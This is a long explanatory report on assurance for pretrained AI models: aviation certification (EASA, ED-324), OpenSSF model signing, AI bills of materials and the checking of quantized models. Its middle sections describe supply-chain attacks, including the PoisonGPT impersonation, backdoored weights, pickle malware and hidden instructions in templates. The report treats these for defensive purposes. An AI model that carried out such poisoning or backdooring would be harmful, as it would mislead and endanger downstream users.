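The proposal does not yet connect these general requirements to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other areas. EASA planned to do that in a second proposal in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the second proposal had not appeared by 10 September 2026. The comment period for the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet published its responses.

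In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, systems that reason from explicit rules, and advanced automation with little or no human involvement. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the paper's opening chapters, the proposal also allows off-the-shelf models such as large language models, with strict limits on how critical their use can be.

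### The delayed ED-324 standard

An international committee of manufacturers, regulators and researchers has been working on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main project is a standard that EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International, an engineers' association, calls ARP6983. It follows the same W-shaped process, and industry hopes that both EASA and the FAA will accept it, as they accepted DO-178C.

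In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE described a draft that covered only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not change after deployment, and only up to level C. It left out information security and human factors.

The committee has repeatedly missed its target dates. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) gave the second quarter of 2025 as the expected date for a first public version. An SAE ballot that ended in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed for June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

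It is therefore still unclear how the published standard will treat pretrained models. Most of the steps that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, from collecting data to training and optimising the model, seem designed for a single company that controls the whole process. An applicant with a downloaded model would need either an exception like EASA's or a supplier willing to share its records.

### Whether the limits are too strict

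EASA will not initially accept machine learning in level A or B components. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, attribute this to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques.

The number of test hours needed also supports a limit near level C. For large aircraft, regulators accept a major failure of a system about once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a catastrophic one once in a billion. Ruling out higher rates with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three times as many failure-free hours, as it would with evidence from past use. Developers of ordinary software don't have to rely on such tests because they also have evidence from traceability and coverage analysis. Without that evidence, a developer could perhaps collect enough test hours for level C but would be very unlikely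 to do so for level A.

Companies have several objections. Bezzecchi and colleagues worry most about differences between regulators, which could force manufacturers to certify the same system twice and make some useful products too expensive, perhaps including systems that help helicopter crews find casualties or avoid obstacles. EASA also does not relax its requirements when a network is only a small part of a larger system. That seems harsh if a simple conventional program checks every answer the network gives, although the developer would still have to show that the check catches dangerous errors.

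Another complaint is that EASA's guidance sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them, as Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. The lack of detail leaves room for better methods, but a small company may not know what will satisfy the regulator until late in a project.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses. Taken literally, that would exclude most neural networks at any level, including those that only offer advice.

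The FAA has a different concern, that the ED-324 draft focuses too much on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. The agency wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly, and show that the deployed system meets them.

The FAA has tried this approach with a tool from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins replaced a slow algorithm with a small neural network and classified the tool as level D, since pilots can ignore its advice. It gave the FAA a description of the network, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how such evidence could meet the existing rules. The case was favourable because Collins had the training records and could presumably compare the network's answers with those of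 the original algorithm.

The FAA's approach suits pretrained models better than EASA's, because a company can measure a downloaded model's errors without knowing how its publisher trained it. But the FAA also wants evidence that the data used to develop the model covers every valid input, which a company cannot show for data it has never seen.

Leaving information security out of ED-324 is harder to defend for borrowed models than the limit on criticality. Learning assurance is designed to find unintentional mistakes, and a company that downloads a model can't control who has access to the data and weights during training, as it could if it trained the model itself. EASA's concept paper covers information security in a separate section, and the ED-324 committee set up an information security subgroup in July 2025. EUROCAE lists the subgroup's output as a report on security concerns, also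 due at the end of 2026, so requirements for checking where a model file came from may take longer.

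## Signing pretrained models: the OpenSSF scheme

A company that wants to use a downloaded model in a device or an aircraft must first check that it has the right files. Attackers have uploaded malicious models to public hubs and imitated well-known developers, and some model files can run code when loaded. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a signing scheme that helps users detect altered files and impostors. Signed records of how developers trained their models are much less advanced.

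### Attacks on model hubs

In 2023 the security company Mithril Security altered GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that it gave a false answer about the first Moon landing but otherwise behaved normally. The company uploaded this version, PoisonGPT, to Hugging Face, the largest model hub, under the name "EleuterAI". Anyone who overlooked the missing "h" could have downloaded it by mistake. Mithril meant this as a demonstration, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite reports of other Hugging Face models that impersonated prominent organisations, and of over a hundred cases of malware on the hub by 2024.

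An attacker can also replace the files of a genuine model. In 2023 researchers found 1,681 leaked access tokens for Hugging Face, which attackers could have used to upload files under other people's names. Some maintainers can change hundreds of models, so a single token could let an attacker compromise many of them.

The file format adds another risk. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call other functions on the user's computer, so loading a malicious file can install malware. In 2022, Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores the weights as plain numbers with a description of their layout. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that only 6.6% of the Hugging Face models released with weights used it. Users' exposure is probably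 lower than this figure suggests, because it counts models rather than downloads and some of the other models use formats that don't have this problem.

### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

A model usually comes as a folder of files, and changing almost any of them can change its behaviour.

| File | What it contains | What an altered copy could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | Give wrong answers or contain a backdoor |
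| Configuration | The model's structure and settings | Make the software use the weights wrongly |
| Tokenizer | Rules for splitting text into pieces | Make the model misread certain words |
| Template | Fixed text placed around the user's request | Add hidden instructions |

The OpenSSF scheme therefore covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and the process goes like this:

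1. The publisher's signing program computes a hash of every file.
2. The program lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, which uses the same in-toto format as the package registries' attestations.
3. The program signs the manifest and saves it in a separate file with the signature and whatever a user needs to check it, such as a certificate.
4. The publisher uploads this file with the model.
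5. The user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. If any hash differs, the check fails.

Because the signature is in a separate file, the scheme works with any model format. Publishers can sign with Sigstore's short-lived keys, their company's own certificates or an ordinary key pair. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends the short-lived keys, partly because the public log would reveal a rogue employee who released a model in the company's name.

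The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, advises publishers in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) to sign a model as soon as possible after training, since an insider could alter it before release. It also advises users to check the signature after downloading the model and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory.

Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through templates and other unsigned files, and finds that signing and checking the complete folder prevents it. This practice is rare on open hubs because people treat templates and configuration files as freely editable.

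### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that a model has not changed since it was signed, and also confirms who made it if the user knows which signer to expect. Mithril could have signed PoisonGPT with its own account, and the signature would have been valid. The check would have failed for a user who told the program to expect EleutherAI, but a user who only looked for a "signed" badge on the model's page might have been reassured.

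An attacker who controls the storage can replace a signed model with an older version that has a known flaw, or with another model by the same publisher. Either replacement would pass a check of the signer alone, because its signature is still valid. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) therefore recommends also checking the model's name and, where possible, its version. The attacker could also delete the signature file, so the user's program has to refuse models without one.

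The signature does not show how the publisher derived the model, including what data it used, or whether the model is fit for a task such as finding collapsed lungs. A signed pickle file can still run harmful code, so CoSAI suggests that organisations set a separate rule on which formats they accept.

Publishers can add signed claims about these other questions. CoSAI distinguishes claims about a model's files, about the process and inputs that produced it, and about its properties, such as its test score. If a signed claim turns out to be false, users can identify the signer and stop trusting them.

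If the maker of the X-ray device fine-tunes a downloaded model, the weights change and the original signature no longer matches. The maker has to check that signature before fine-tuning, then sign the new model and record which model it started from. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a running system may also combine models, templates and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. These components can come from several publishers, so one signature may not cover everything that affects the answer.

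### The time needed to hash a large model

Signing adds about half a second to the hashing, which can take half an hour for a very large model. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured these times on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory. To speed up the hashing, their program splits large files into 1 GB pieces, hashes the pieces in parallel and then hashes the list of results.

| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash |
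|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1 second |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 GB | 2 minutes 47 seconds |
| Falcon-180B | 334 GB | 4 minutes 26 seconds |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 32 minutes |

The jump between the first two rows occurs because the smaller model fitted in the server's memory, but the server had to read much of the larger one from disk, which is far slower than computing the hashes.

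A user can avoid the extra wait by hashing the files as they arrive. Kliukovkin tested this with 140 GB of files, about the size of a model with 70 billion weights. Downloading them took 37 minutes, and hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing them afterwards added 53%, because the computer had to read everything from disk again. However, a check made during the download cannot detect later changes to the files.

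*Sentry* deals with later changes by hashing the weights after they are loaded into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that will run the model. The GPU computes thousands of hashes at once and combines them in a tree. The fastest method was 11 to 269 times as fast as an ordinary processor (CPU). The highest figure is for SHA-3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. For SHA-256, the more common choice, the method was about 30 times as fast on the GPU used for the main tests and 52 times as fast on an A100. The gain was smaller because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256.

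The largest model in these tests had 1.6 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Hashing it took up to 26 seconds on the CPU, but the GPU was fast enough to make checking it before every use practical. The method should also suit larger models because it does not need a second read from disk, but it would need separate testing on models spread over many GPUs. It covers only the weights, so users still have to check the tokenizer and other files in the usual way.

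### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA, which makes most of the processors used for AI, was the first large publisher to adopt the scheme. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Google's hub, Kaggle, worked with Meiklejohn and colleagues to build signing into its site. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the scheme, reported in 2025 that Google was still at the prototype stage.

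Hugging Face has an older system that lets publishers sign each change to a model with a long-lived GPG key that they must manage themselves. Fewer than 2% of models use it, according to two studies that Meiklejohn and colleagues cite. PyPI offered similar signatures for Python packages but dropped them in 2023, after few publishers had used them and users could not verify many of the signatures.

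Publishers could add an OpenSSF signature to a Hugging Face model without support from the hub, because the signature is just another file. The developers of the most popular open-weight models, such as Qwen and DeepSeek, do not seem to do this routinely. Kliukovkin reviewed the scheme's adoption in July 2026 and gave only one publisher, NVIDIA, as an example.

NVIDIA's signatures help only users who check them. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains how to do this manually with a separate program. NVIDIA's software for running models automatically checks the files against stored hashes, but this is not the same as checking the signature.

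Kliukovkin, a KServe contributor, found that this widely used system for running models on servers had no automatic signature check either. An add-on from the Sigstore project can verify signatures before a model starts, but it does not control how KServe downloads the files. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe's download step and refusing to start a model if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature. KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

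### The argument that training is a build

A signature made after training does not reveal tampering during training. ByteDance reportedly fired an intern in 2024 for interfering with the training of its models. If nobody had noticed the interference, the company could have signed the damaged models in good faith.

In *Increasing transparency in AI security* (2023), engineers at Google argued that training is a kind of build and training data a kind of dependency, so the defences used for ordinary software should work for models too. They saw no need to extend SLSA for machine learning. They recommended that developers protect the training system against tampering and have it produce a signed record, as they would for any other build.

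Such a record could reveal that the developer used bad data or stopped training too early. If someone found a vulnerability in a training framework, users could search the records for models that might need retraining.

The engineers acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models as inputs. They recommended existing build services such as GitHub Actions only for training that does not need GPUs or TPUs (Google's AI processors), which excludes nearly all large models. The tool they released for making training records was experimental and meant for smaller models.

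| Part of the record | Software build | Training a large model |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A commit in a public repository | A commit, often in a private repository |
| Dependencies | Named packages with fixed versions | Huge datasets, often secret, and perhaps an earlier model |
| Build system | Often a service run by another company | Often the developer's own computers |
| Output | The hash of the package | The hash of the weights |

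The analogy works well for the source and the output, but less well for the other two rows. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, and *Sentry* cites research showing that an attacker can buy an expired address and change the content served there. A record with the hash of such a list would be accurate even if the developer had trained on altered data, so the record would have to include a hash of the data the developer downloaded.

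SLSA's higher levels depend on a build platform that can stop developers from falsifying their records. A company that trains a model on its own computers controls both the training and the record. Its signed record could help it catch outside attackers or a single rogue employee, but anyone else relying on the record would still have to trust the company about the rest. They also cannot usually check the record by repeating the training, as they could by repeating a reproducible build.

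### Training records since 2023

Tools for signing finished models have advanced faster than tools for recording how models were trained. When Sigstore announced version 1.0 of its model-signing program in 2025, it described trusted records of training as a future step. CoSAI wrote in September 2025 that support for these records was planned for later releases. SLSA has since added levels for source code, but none specifically for training.

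Most publishers do not provide even the basic facts that such a record would contain. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million Hugging Face models. Only 7.1% listed a training dataset in the standard field, and 29.6% listed a base model, though some of the rest were presumably trained from scratch and had no base model to list. The information that is published is unsigned, and anyone with access to the publisher's account could change it.

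*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a much longer chain of signed records. The first record contains a hash that represents the whole training dataset. Later records describe the weights, any quantized copy (one stored at lower precision) and the server that runs the model. Each of these includes the hash of the previous record. The server also signs every answer it gives, so a hospital could trace a suspicious answer back through the chain to a particular model and dataset.

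The links would show that nobody had changed or swapped the records, but not that the first record was true. In Sharif's format, the developer states how many suspicious documents it found in the data and whether it had a licence for all of them, and a dishonest developer could sign false answers. Someone who stole the developer's main key could forge the whole chain.

Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The proposal is a personal draft, not an adopted standard. The first version, from March 2026, was due to expire in October, and Liu and Tsai list a second version from August.

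### Proving what was in a dataset

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way for developers to answer specific questions about training data that they want to keep secret. For example, a developer could prove that a certain copyrighted photograph was not in the dataset. The method has four steps:

1. The developer uses a secret key to compute a position for each item in the dataset. The positions look random, but the developer can prove that a given item belongs at a given position.
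2. At each position, the developer stores a hash of the item combined with a random number, which keeps the item secret.
3. The developer joins these hashes into a tree, much like Sigstore's log, and publishes the root with the model.
4. When someone asks about an item, the developer proves where it belongs and shows that its hash is there or that the position is empty.

Building a tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds, so cost is not a serious obstacle.

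An aircraft maker could use such proofs to confirm that its test images were not in a downloaded model's training data. But a proof covers only exact copies. A resized test image would have a different hash, so the model's developer could prove that the original was absent even if the training data included the resized one.

The method also depends on the developer building the tree honestly. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave an item out and still train on it. They suggest that a regulator could check the training in confidence, or that a trusted execution environment (hardware that signs a statement of which code it ran) could build the tree.

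### A gate for downloaded models

Signatures and training records are useful only if someone acts on them. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes an automatic gate that every model must pass before an organisation trains it further or deploys it. The gate would check for two kinds of signed claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software versions, settings and hardware. Release claims cover the model's identity, file format, any bundled code, security scan results and the permissions the model needs to run.

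The gate would check the signatures, confirm that the claims refer to the exact files and scan those files for malicious code. It would then allow the model, block it or quarantine it for a person to examine, and record the reasons.

Tan and colleagues give the example of a team that downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code. The gate would quarantine the model, and the team would need to convert it to a safe format or obtain the missing evidence. If the organisation also ran the model in an isolated test system and detected an attempt to contact an unknown server, the gate would block the model.

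The maker of the X-ray device could use such a gate to keep out unsigned updates and unsafe formats. Passing the gate would not show that a model was fit for reading X-rays, and Tan and colleagues accept that file scans cannot reliably find a subtle backdoor. Malicious files can also have valid attestations, as they did in the TanStack attack.

The gate is still a design. Tan and colleagues plan to test it on known malicious files from Hugging Face, a reconstructed attack on the PyTorch training framework and models with planted backdoors, and to measure how often staff make exceptions. The frequency of exceptions may determine whether the gate is useful. So few publishers sign their models that a strict version would quarantine almost everything, and busy staff might start approving models without looking closely.

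## Lists of components for AI systems: the G7 minimum elements

A company that has verified a model's signature also needs to know which of its products contain the model, in case someone later finds a fault in it. For ordinary software, manufacturers list each product's components in a software bill of materials (SBOM). In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out what such a list should contain for an AI system. For a popular open-weight model, anyone can fill in most of the entries about the model itself, but usually only the publisher could fill in those about its training data.

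### How an SBOM helps when someone announces a flaw

The flaw in Log4j became public in December 2021. An attacker could type specially written text into, say, a login form. If the program used Log4j to record that text, the library could fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. Upgrading the library was fairly easy, but many companies did not know which of their programs contained it, because other libraries had included it.

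A company with SBOMs for all its software can search them instead:

1. The library's developers publish an advisory that names the component and the affected versions.
2. The company searches its SBOMs for that component.
3. For each match, it follows the recorded dependencies up to the product that contains the component.
4. It checks whether the product's maker has issued a statement on whether the flaw affects the product.
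5. It updates the affected products or disconnects them.

The table shows how a component list for a hospital's scheduling program might describe Log4j, using the component fields in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

| Field | Example | New in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Apache Software Foundation | No |
| Name | Apache Log4j Core | No |
| Version | 2.14.1 | No |
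| Identifier | pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1 | No |
| Dependency relationship | Part of a reporting library, which is part of the scheduling program | No |
| Licence | Apache-2.0 | Yes |
| Hash value | The hash of the library's file | Yes |
| Hash algorithm | SHA-256 | Yes |

According to CISA, organisations with SBOMs can respond to a new vulnerability significantly faster than those without, although it gives no measurements.

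### What changed in the 2026 general elements

CISA wrote the 2026 document with agencies from 13 other countries. It replaces a list that another US agency, the NTIA, published in 2021, and raises the number of data fields from seven to 17. Three of the ten new fields describe components. The other seven describe the SBOM itself: its version, its author's signature, the name and version of its format, the name and version of the tool that made it, and the stage of development at which the author made it. The stage matters because a list made from source code can differ from one made by scanning the finished program.

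The most important change is probably that the 2026 version calls for an SBOM to list every component, however indirect. The 2021 version required only top-level dependencies, so an SBOM could have met it and still omitted a copy of Log4j twelve levels down. With the full list, the hospital should be able to conclude that a flaw in a component does not affect a product if that component is missing from the product's SBOM.

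SBOM authors should now also distinguish between information they don't have and information they are withholding. The 2021 version treated both as "known unknowns". Customers can then press a supplier for information it is withholding. CISA suggests that customers may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential facts about a component.

These fields apply to AI systems too, but they suit models poorly. CISA lets authors leave out files that are not code, which could include a model's weights, and no field covers training data. For AI systems, CISA refers readers to the G7's list.

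### The G7's seven clusters

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group designed *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements* to supplement the general SBOM. The document has 50 elements in seven clusters, and none of them is mandatory.

| Cluster | Elements | What the author records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool; how components depend on each other |
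| System level properties | 9 | The system's name, producer, version and parts; how data moves through it; its intended use |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, producer, version, hash, licence, structure, training methods and limitations |
| Datasets properties | 10 | Each dataset's name, content, hash, origin, statistics, sensitivity and licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
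| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests; operating figures such as uptime and response time |

The metadata cluster mostly repeats the general SBOM, but it also lets an author record that one component derives from another, as a fine-tuned model does from its base model.

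The system cluster covers any outside services the system calls and whether customers' data is used to improve the model. This matters for products that send requests to a closed model on another company's servers, because such products may contain no model file.

The models cluster covers lineage, including the model that a developer fine-tuned and any model whose outputs the developer used for training. The producer element can name several companies, since one may have trained the original model and another fine-tuned it.

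The datasets cluster covers data used throughout the model's life, including test data. For each dataset, the author should record where the data came from and how it was collected, cleaned and labelled. For synthetic data, the author should describe how a computer generated it. The sensitivity element shows whether the data includes personal, copyrighted or medical material.

The infrastructure cluster can link to a separate list of hardware. The security cluster covers defences such as access controls and filters against malicious instructions. The working group considered an element for how independently a system acts, but left it out because countries may deal with this differently, for example through safety rules.

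A complete list would help with integrity and authorship, because it would contain hashes and producers' names. It would describe derivation in much more detail than most publishers do now, but nobody could repeat the training from it, because the G7 included no elements for the training code or random seeds. It would also contain little about fitness, because the performance cluster covers security and uptime but not how often the system is right. The maker of the X-ray device could fill in both elements without giving the share of collapsed lungs the device finds.

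*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, criticises the list for a different reason. It argues that voluntary elements cannot serve as a baseline and that some, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. It proposes starting with a shorter list of names, versions, hashes, licences, suppliers and links to documentation, and adding harder entries, such as the data's country of origin and processing history, once people agree on how to record them.

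### Filling in the list for Llama 3.1 8B

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is an open-weight chat model that Meta released in July 2024. Meta's model card is fairly detailed for an open-weight model. The table shows the main elements of the models and datasets clusters, filled in from the model card and the model's Hugging Face page.

| Element | Entry | Can an outsider fill it in? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and producer | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta | Yes |
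| Identifier | meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, plus the revision | Yes |
| Timestamp | 23 July 2024 | Yes |
| Hash | Computed from the downloaded files | Yes |
| Structure | A transformer (the usual design for language models) with 8 billion weights | Yes |
| Input and output | Takes text and produces text and code; handles up to 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once | Yes |
| Licence | Llama 3.1 Community License | Yes |
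| Lineage | Fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B | Yes |
| Training methods | Pretraining, then fine-tuning on example answers and human preferences | In outline |
| Dataset provenance | About 15 trillion tokens from "publicly available sources"; public instruction datasets; over 25 million synthetic examples | Only in general terms |
| Dataset names and identifiers | None for the pretraining data | No |
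| Dataset hashes | None | No |
| Dataset licences | None for the pretraining data | No |

Under CISA's rule, an outsider would mark the missing entries as unknown, but Meta would have to mark most of them as withheld because it presumably has the information. The remaining clusters mostly describe the product that uses the model, so the product's maker would have to fill them in.

Most models have far sparser records, and few models on Hugging Face even name a training dataset in the standard field. A tool called ALOHA can automatically turn a model's Hugging Face page into a bill of materials, but it cannot add anything the publisher left out. ALOHA also cannot detect false entries, because it does not observe the training, as Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) point out in *AIBoMGen*.

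### Generating the record during training

AIBoMGen is a prototype platform that trains the model itself and records what it did:

1. The developer uploads a dataset, a starting model and settings such as the number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. The platform trains the model with its own program, in an isolated environment where the developer cannot run any code.
3. It records the inputs, settings, software environment and results.
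4. It hashes the files and puts the hashes in a signed in-toto statement, as package registries do.
5. It generates a bill of materials in CycloneDX, one of the two common SBOM formats, and signs that too.

Anyone with the platform's public key can then check the signatures and compare the hashes with the files. If the developer swapped the dataset or the model after training, the hashes would no longer match.

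Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. These training jobs were small and ran on a consumer graphics card. Hashing many terabytes of data could take hours, but that is still short compared with the weeks or months needed to train a large model.

The platform's main limitation is that it supports only a few fixed workflows, which all use the machine-learning framework TensorFlow to classify images or table rows or to predict numbers from them. Vandendriessche and colleagues restricted it this way because developers who could run their own code on the platform might be able to falsify the record. But developers of large language models nearly always write their own training code, so they could not use the platform as it stands.

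The maker of the X-ray device might be able to use the platform, since finding collapsed lungs is an image-sorting task. The signed record would then be good evidence of how the maker fine-tuned the model. It would also contain a hash of the downloaded base model, but no evidence of how the publisher trained it. The platform also doesn't look for poisoned data, such as X-rays that someone altered before the maker uploaded them.

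Users also have to trust whoever runs the platform and holds its only signing key. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a service, but they say the current version is unsuitable for production.

### European law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software that can connect to a network, and will require manufacturers to draw up an SBOM for each product. According to the online guide *Software bill of materials (SBOM)*, they can keep it private but must give it to the authorities on a reasoned request. The SBOM only has to cover top-level dependencies, as in the 2021 US list, so a manufacturer could comply without listing a copy of Log4j nested several levels down. The Act defines an SBOM as a record of the components in a product's software. This definition could cover a model, but probably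 not its training data.

This duty applies to products placed on the market from 11 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *Preparing For The EU Cyber Resilience Act*. The Act exempts medical devices and certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules.

Manufacturers already need to know what is in their products, because a separate reporting duty began on 11 September 2026 and covers products that were already on sale. According to ITPro's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they must report a vulnerability within 24 hours if attackers are exploiting it, and send a fuller report within 72 hours. Ilkka Turunen of Sonatype, which sells software for tracking components, told ITPro that companies will find these deadlines nearly impossible to meet if they have to work out by hand which products contain a vulnerable component.

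The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to document the system's design, software components, training methods and data, including where the data came from. The Act does not require a bill of materials as such, but the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the G7 list to help companies meet some of these duties (*US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements*, 2026).

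In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The later date probably applies to the X-ray device.

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the postponement did not affect developers of general-purpose models. Their duties began on 2 August 2025 and include publishing a summary of their training content. According to WunderGraph's *AI governance*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began, which should include Llama 3.1. A summary could fill some of the gaps in the table above, but it would not contain the hashes needed to identify the exact data.

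### The US supplier attestation and its withdrawal

The US government tried to get similar assurances from its own suppliers. From 2022, federal policy required agencies to collect a signed form from software producers before using their products. In the form, the producer attested that it followed certain secure development practices.

The reversal began in June 2025, when the Trump administration dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) reports that many in the industry took this as a sign that the administration disliked the form. On 23 January 2026, the Office of Management and Budget withdrew the requirement in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026). It called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said the policy had ignored insecure hardware. Each agency now decides what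 evidence it wants. It can still use the form, and it can write a contract that requires an SBOM on request.

Some narrower US rules remain. Makers of internet-connected medical devices must still give the FDA an SBOM. The Commerce Department proposed requiring carmakers and importers to file one under its rules on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, but companies objected that the information was sensitive. According to Morgan Lewis, the final rule instead lets carmakers and importers certify that they have checked their suppliers, and keep the evidence in case the department asks for it.

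A new contract clause covers some federal purchases of language models. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that since 19 October 2026, companies selling them through the General Services Administration have had to vet subcontractors that handle government data, and may use the subcontractors' attestations as evidence. They must also give notice of changes to the model, even if another company controls it.

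### How much an unverified list is worth

Many of these rules rely on companies' statements about their own products. A bill of materials can contain mistakes or lies, and an attacker who adds a backdoor will not list it. Signing the list does not solve this, and CISA acknowledges that other methods are needed to check whether a list is accurate and complete.

Even so, an unverified list is useful for finding affected products. Few companies have a reason to lie about which logging library they use, and a list with some mistakes is better than none. After Freund disclosed the XZ Utils backdoor, for example, a manufacturer could have searched its SBOMs for versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Customers can also partly check an SBOM by scanning the finished program for components its author left out.

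Companies could use lists of training data in the same way. In 2023 researchers at Stanford found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. A company with a record of its models' training data could have checked quickly whether it was affected.

Claims about training data are much harder to check than claims about software, because nobody can scan a model's weights to find out which datasets it was trained on. Developers also have more reason to withhold this information. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest developers treat their training data as a trade secret, so details about it are often missing for the most widely used models.

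The law might deter suppliers from making false claims. A supplier that lied to a customer could be sued for breach of contract, and one that lied to the US government could be penalised under the laws against false claims. This requires specific claims. It would be hard to prove that data did not come from "publicly available sources", whereas a leaked file could contradict a list of named datasets with hashes. Someone also has to discover the lie, perhaps an employee or a lawyer who obtains internal documents in a lawsuit. The withdrawal of the federal form weakened this deterrent, because suppliers no longer have to sign the same statement for every agency.

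Friedman and Leiserson also describe a requirement that governments and customers could adopt before anyone agrees on a standard list. Companies would have to keep records of their models and data and answer specific questions, such as whether they had used a particular dataset. This would protect trade secrets better than publishing everything, but customers would still have to trust the company's answers. The published tree of hashes that Meiklejohn and colleagues propose would give customers somewhat stronger evidence.

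## Rebuilding the compressed models people download: a test of 198 repositories

An entry for Llama 3.1 8B in a bill of materials may not identify the file that a product runs. The model is about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, so people who run it on an ordinary computer usually download a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower precision. llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models, includes a tool for making these copies. The tool's guide, llama.cpp's *quantize*, lists a common 4-bit version at 4.9 GB.

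Anyone can publish a quantized copy of a model, and the publisher is usually not the developer. *MemVanta* (2026) warns that "same model" is therefore too vague a description, and recommends recording the file's exact name, size, hash, quantization type and source.

Liu and Tsai tested whether outsiders can check that a quantized copy comes from the original weights by quantizing those weights again and comparing the two copies. Quantization takes far less computing than training, so they could run their experiments on one Apple computer and one workstation.

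### Why a signature on the original weights is not enough

Quantizing or fine-tuning a signed model changes its weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. Whoever quantizes the model can sign the new copy, even if they added a backdoor while quantizing.

Of the four questions, the signatures cover integrity and authorship for each file, but they don't show that the copy was derived from the original weights. To show that, somebody has to quantize the signed weights again and get the same file.

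### How quantization turns weights into small integers

A model keeps its weights in a few hundred tables, called tensors. A common 4-bit type called Q4_K divides each tensor into blocks of 256 weights, and each block into eight groups of 32. For each group, the quantization tool chooses a minimum and a scale, and replaces every weight with a code, a whole number from 0 to 15. The program that runs the model then recovers an approximate weight:

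weight ≈ minimum + scale × code

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45 and the scale is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 is then 8.4 steps above the minimum. The tool stores it as 8, and the program reads it back as 0.10.

Modular's *block_Q4_K* gives the layout of a block. The codes take 128 bytes, the groups' scales and minimums take 12, and two numbers that apply to the whole block take 4. A block therefore stores 256 weights in 144 bytes, or 4.5 bits per weight.

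The tool searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error, rather than just taking the scale from the smallest and largest weights. Publishers can also supply a calibration file, called an importance matrix, which they make by running the model on sample text. The search then counts errors in some weights more heavily than in others.

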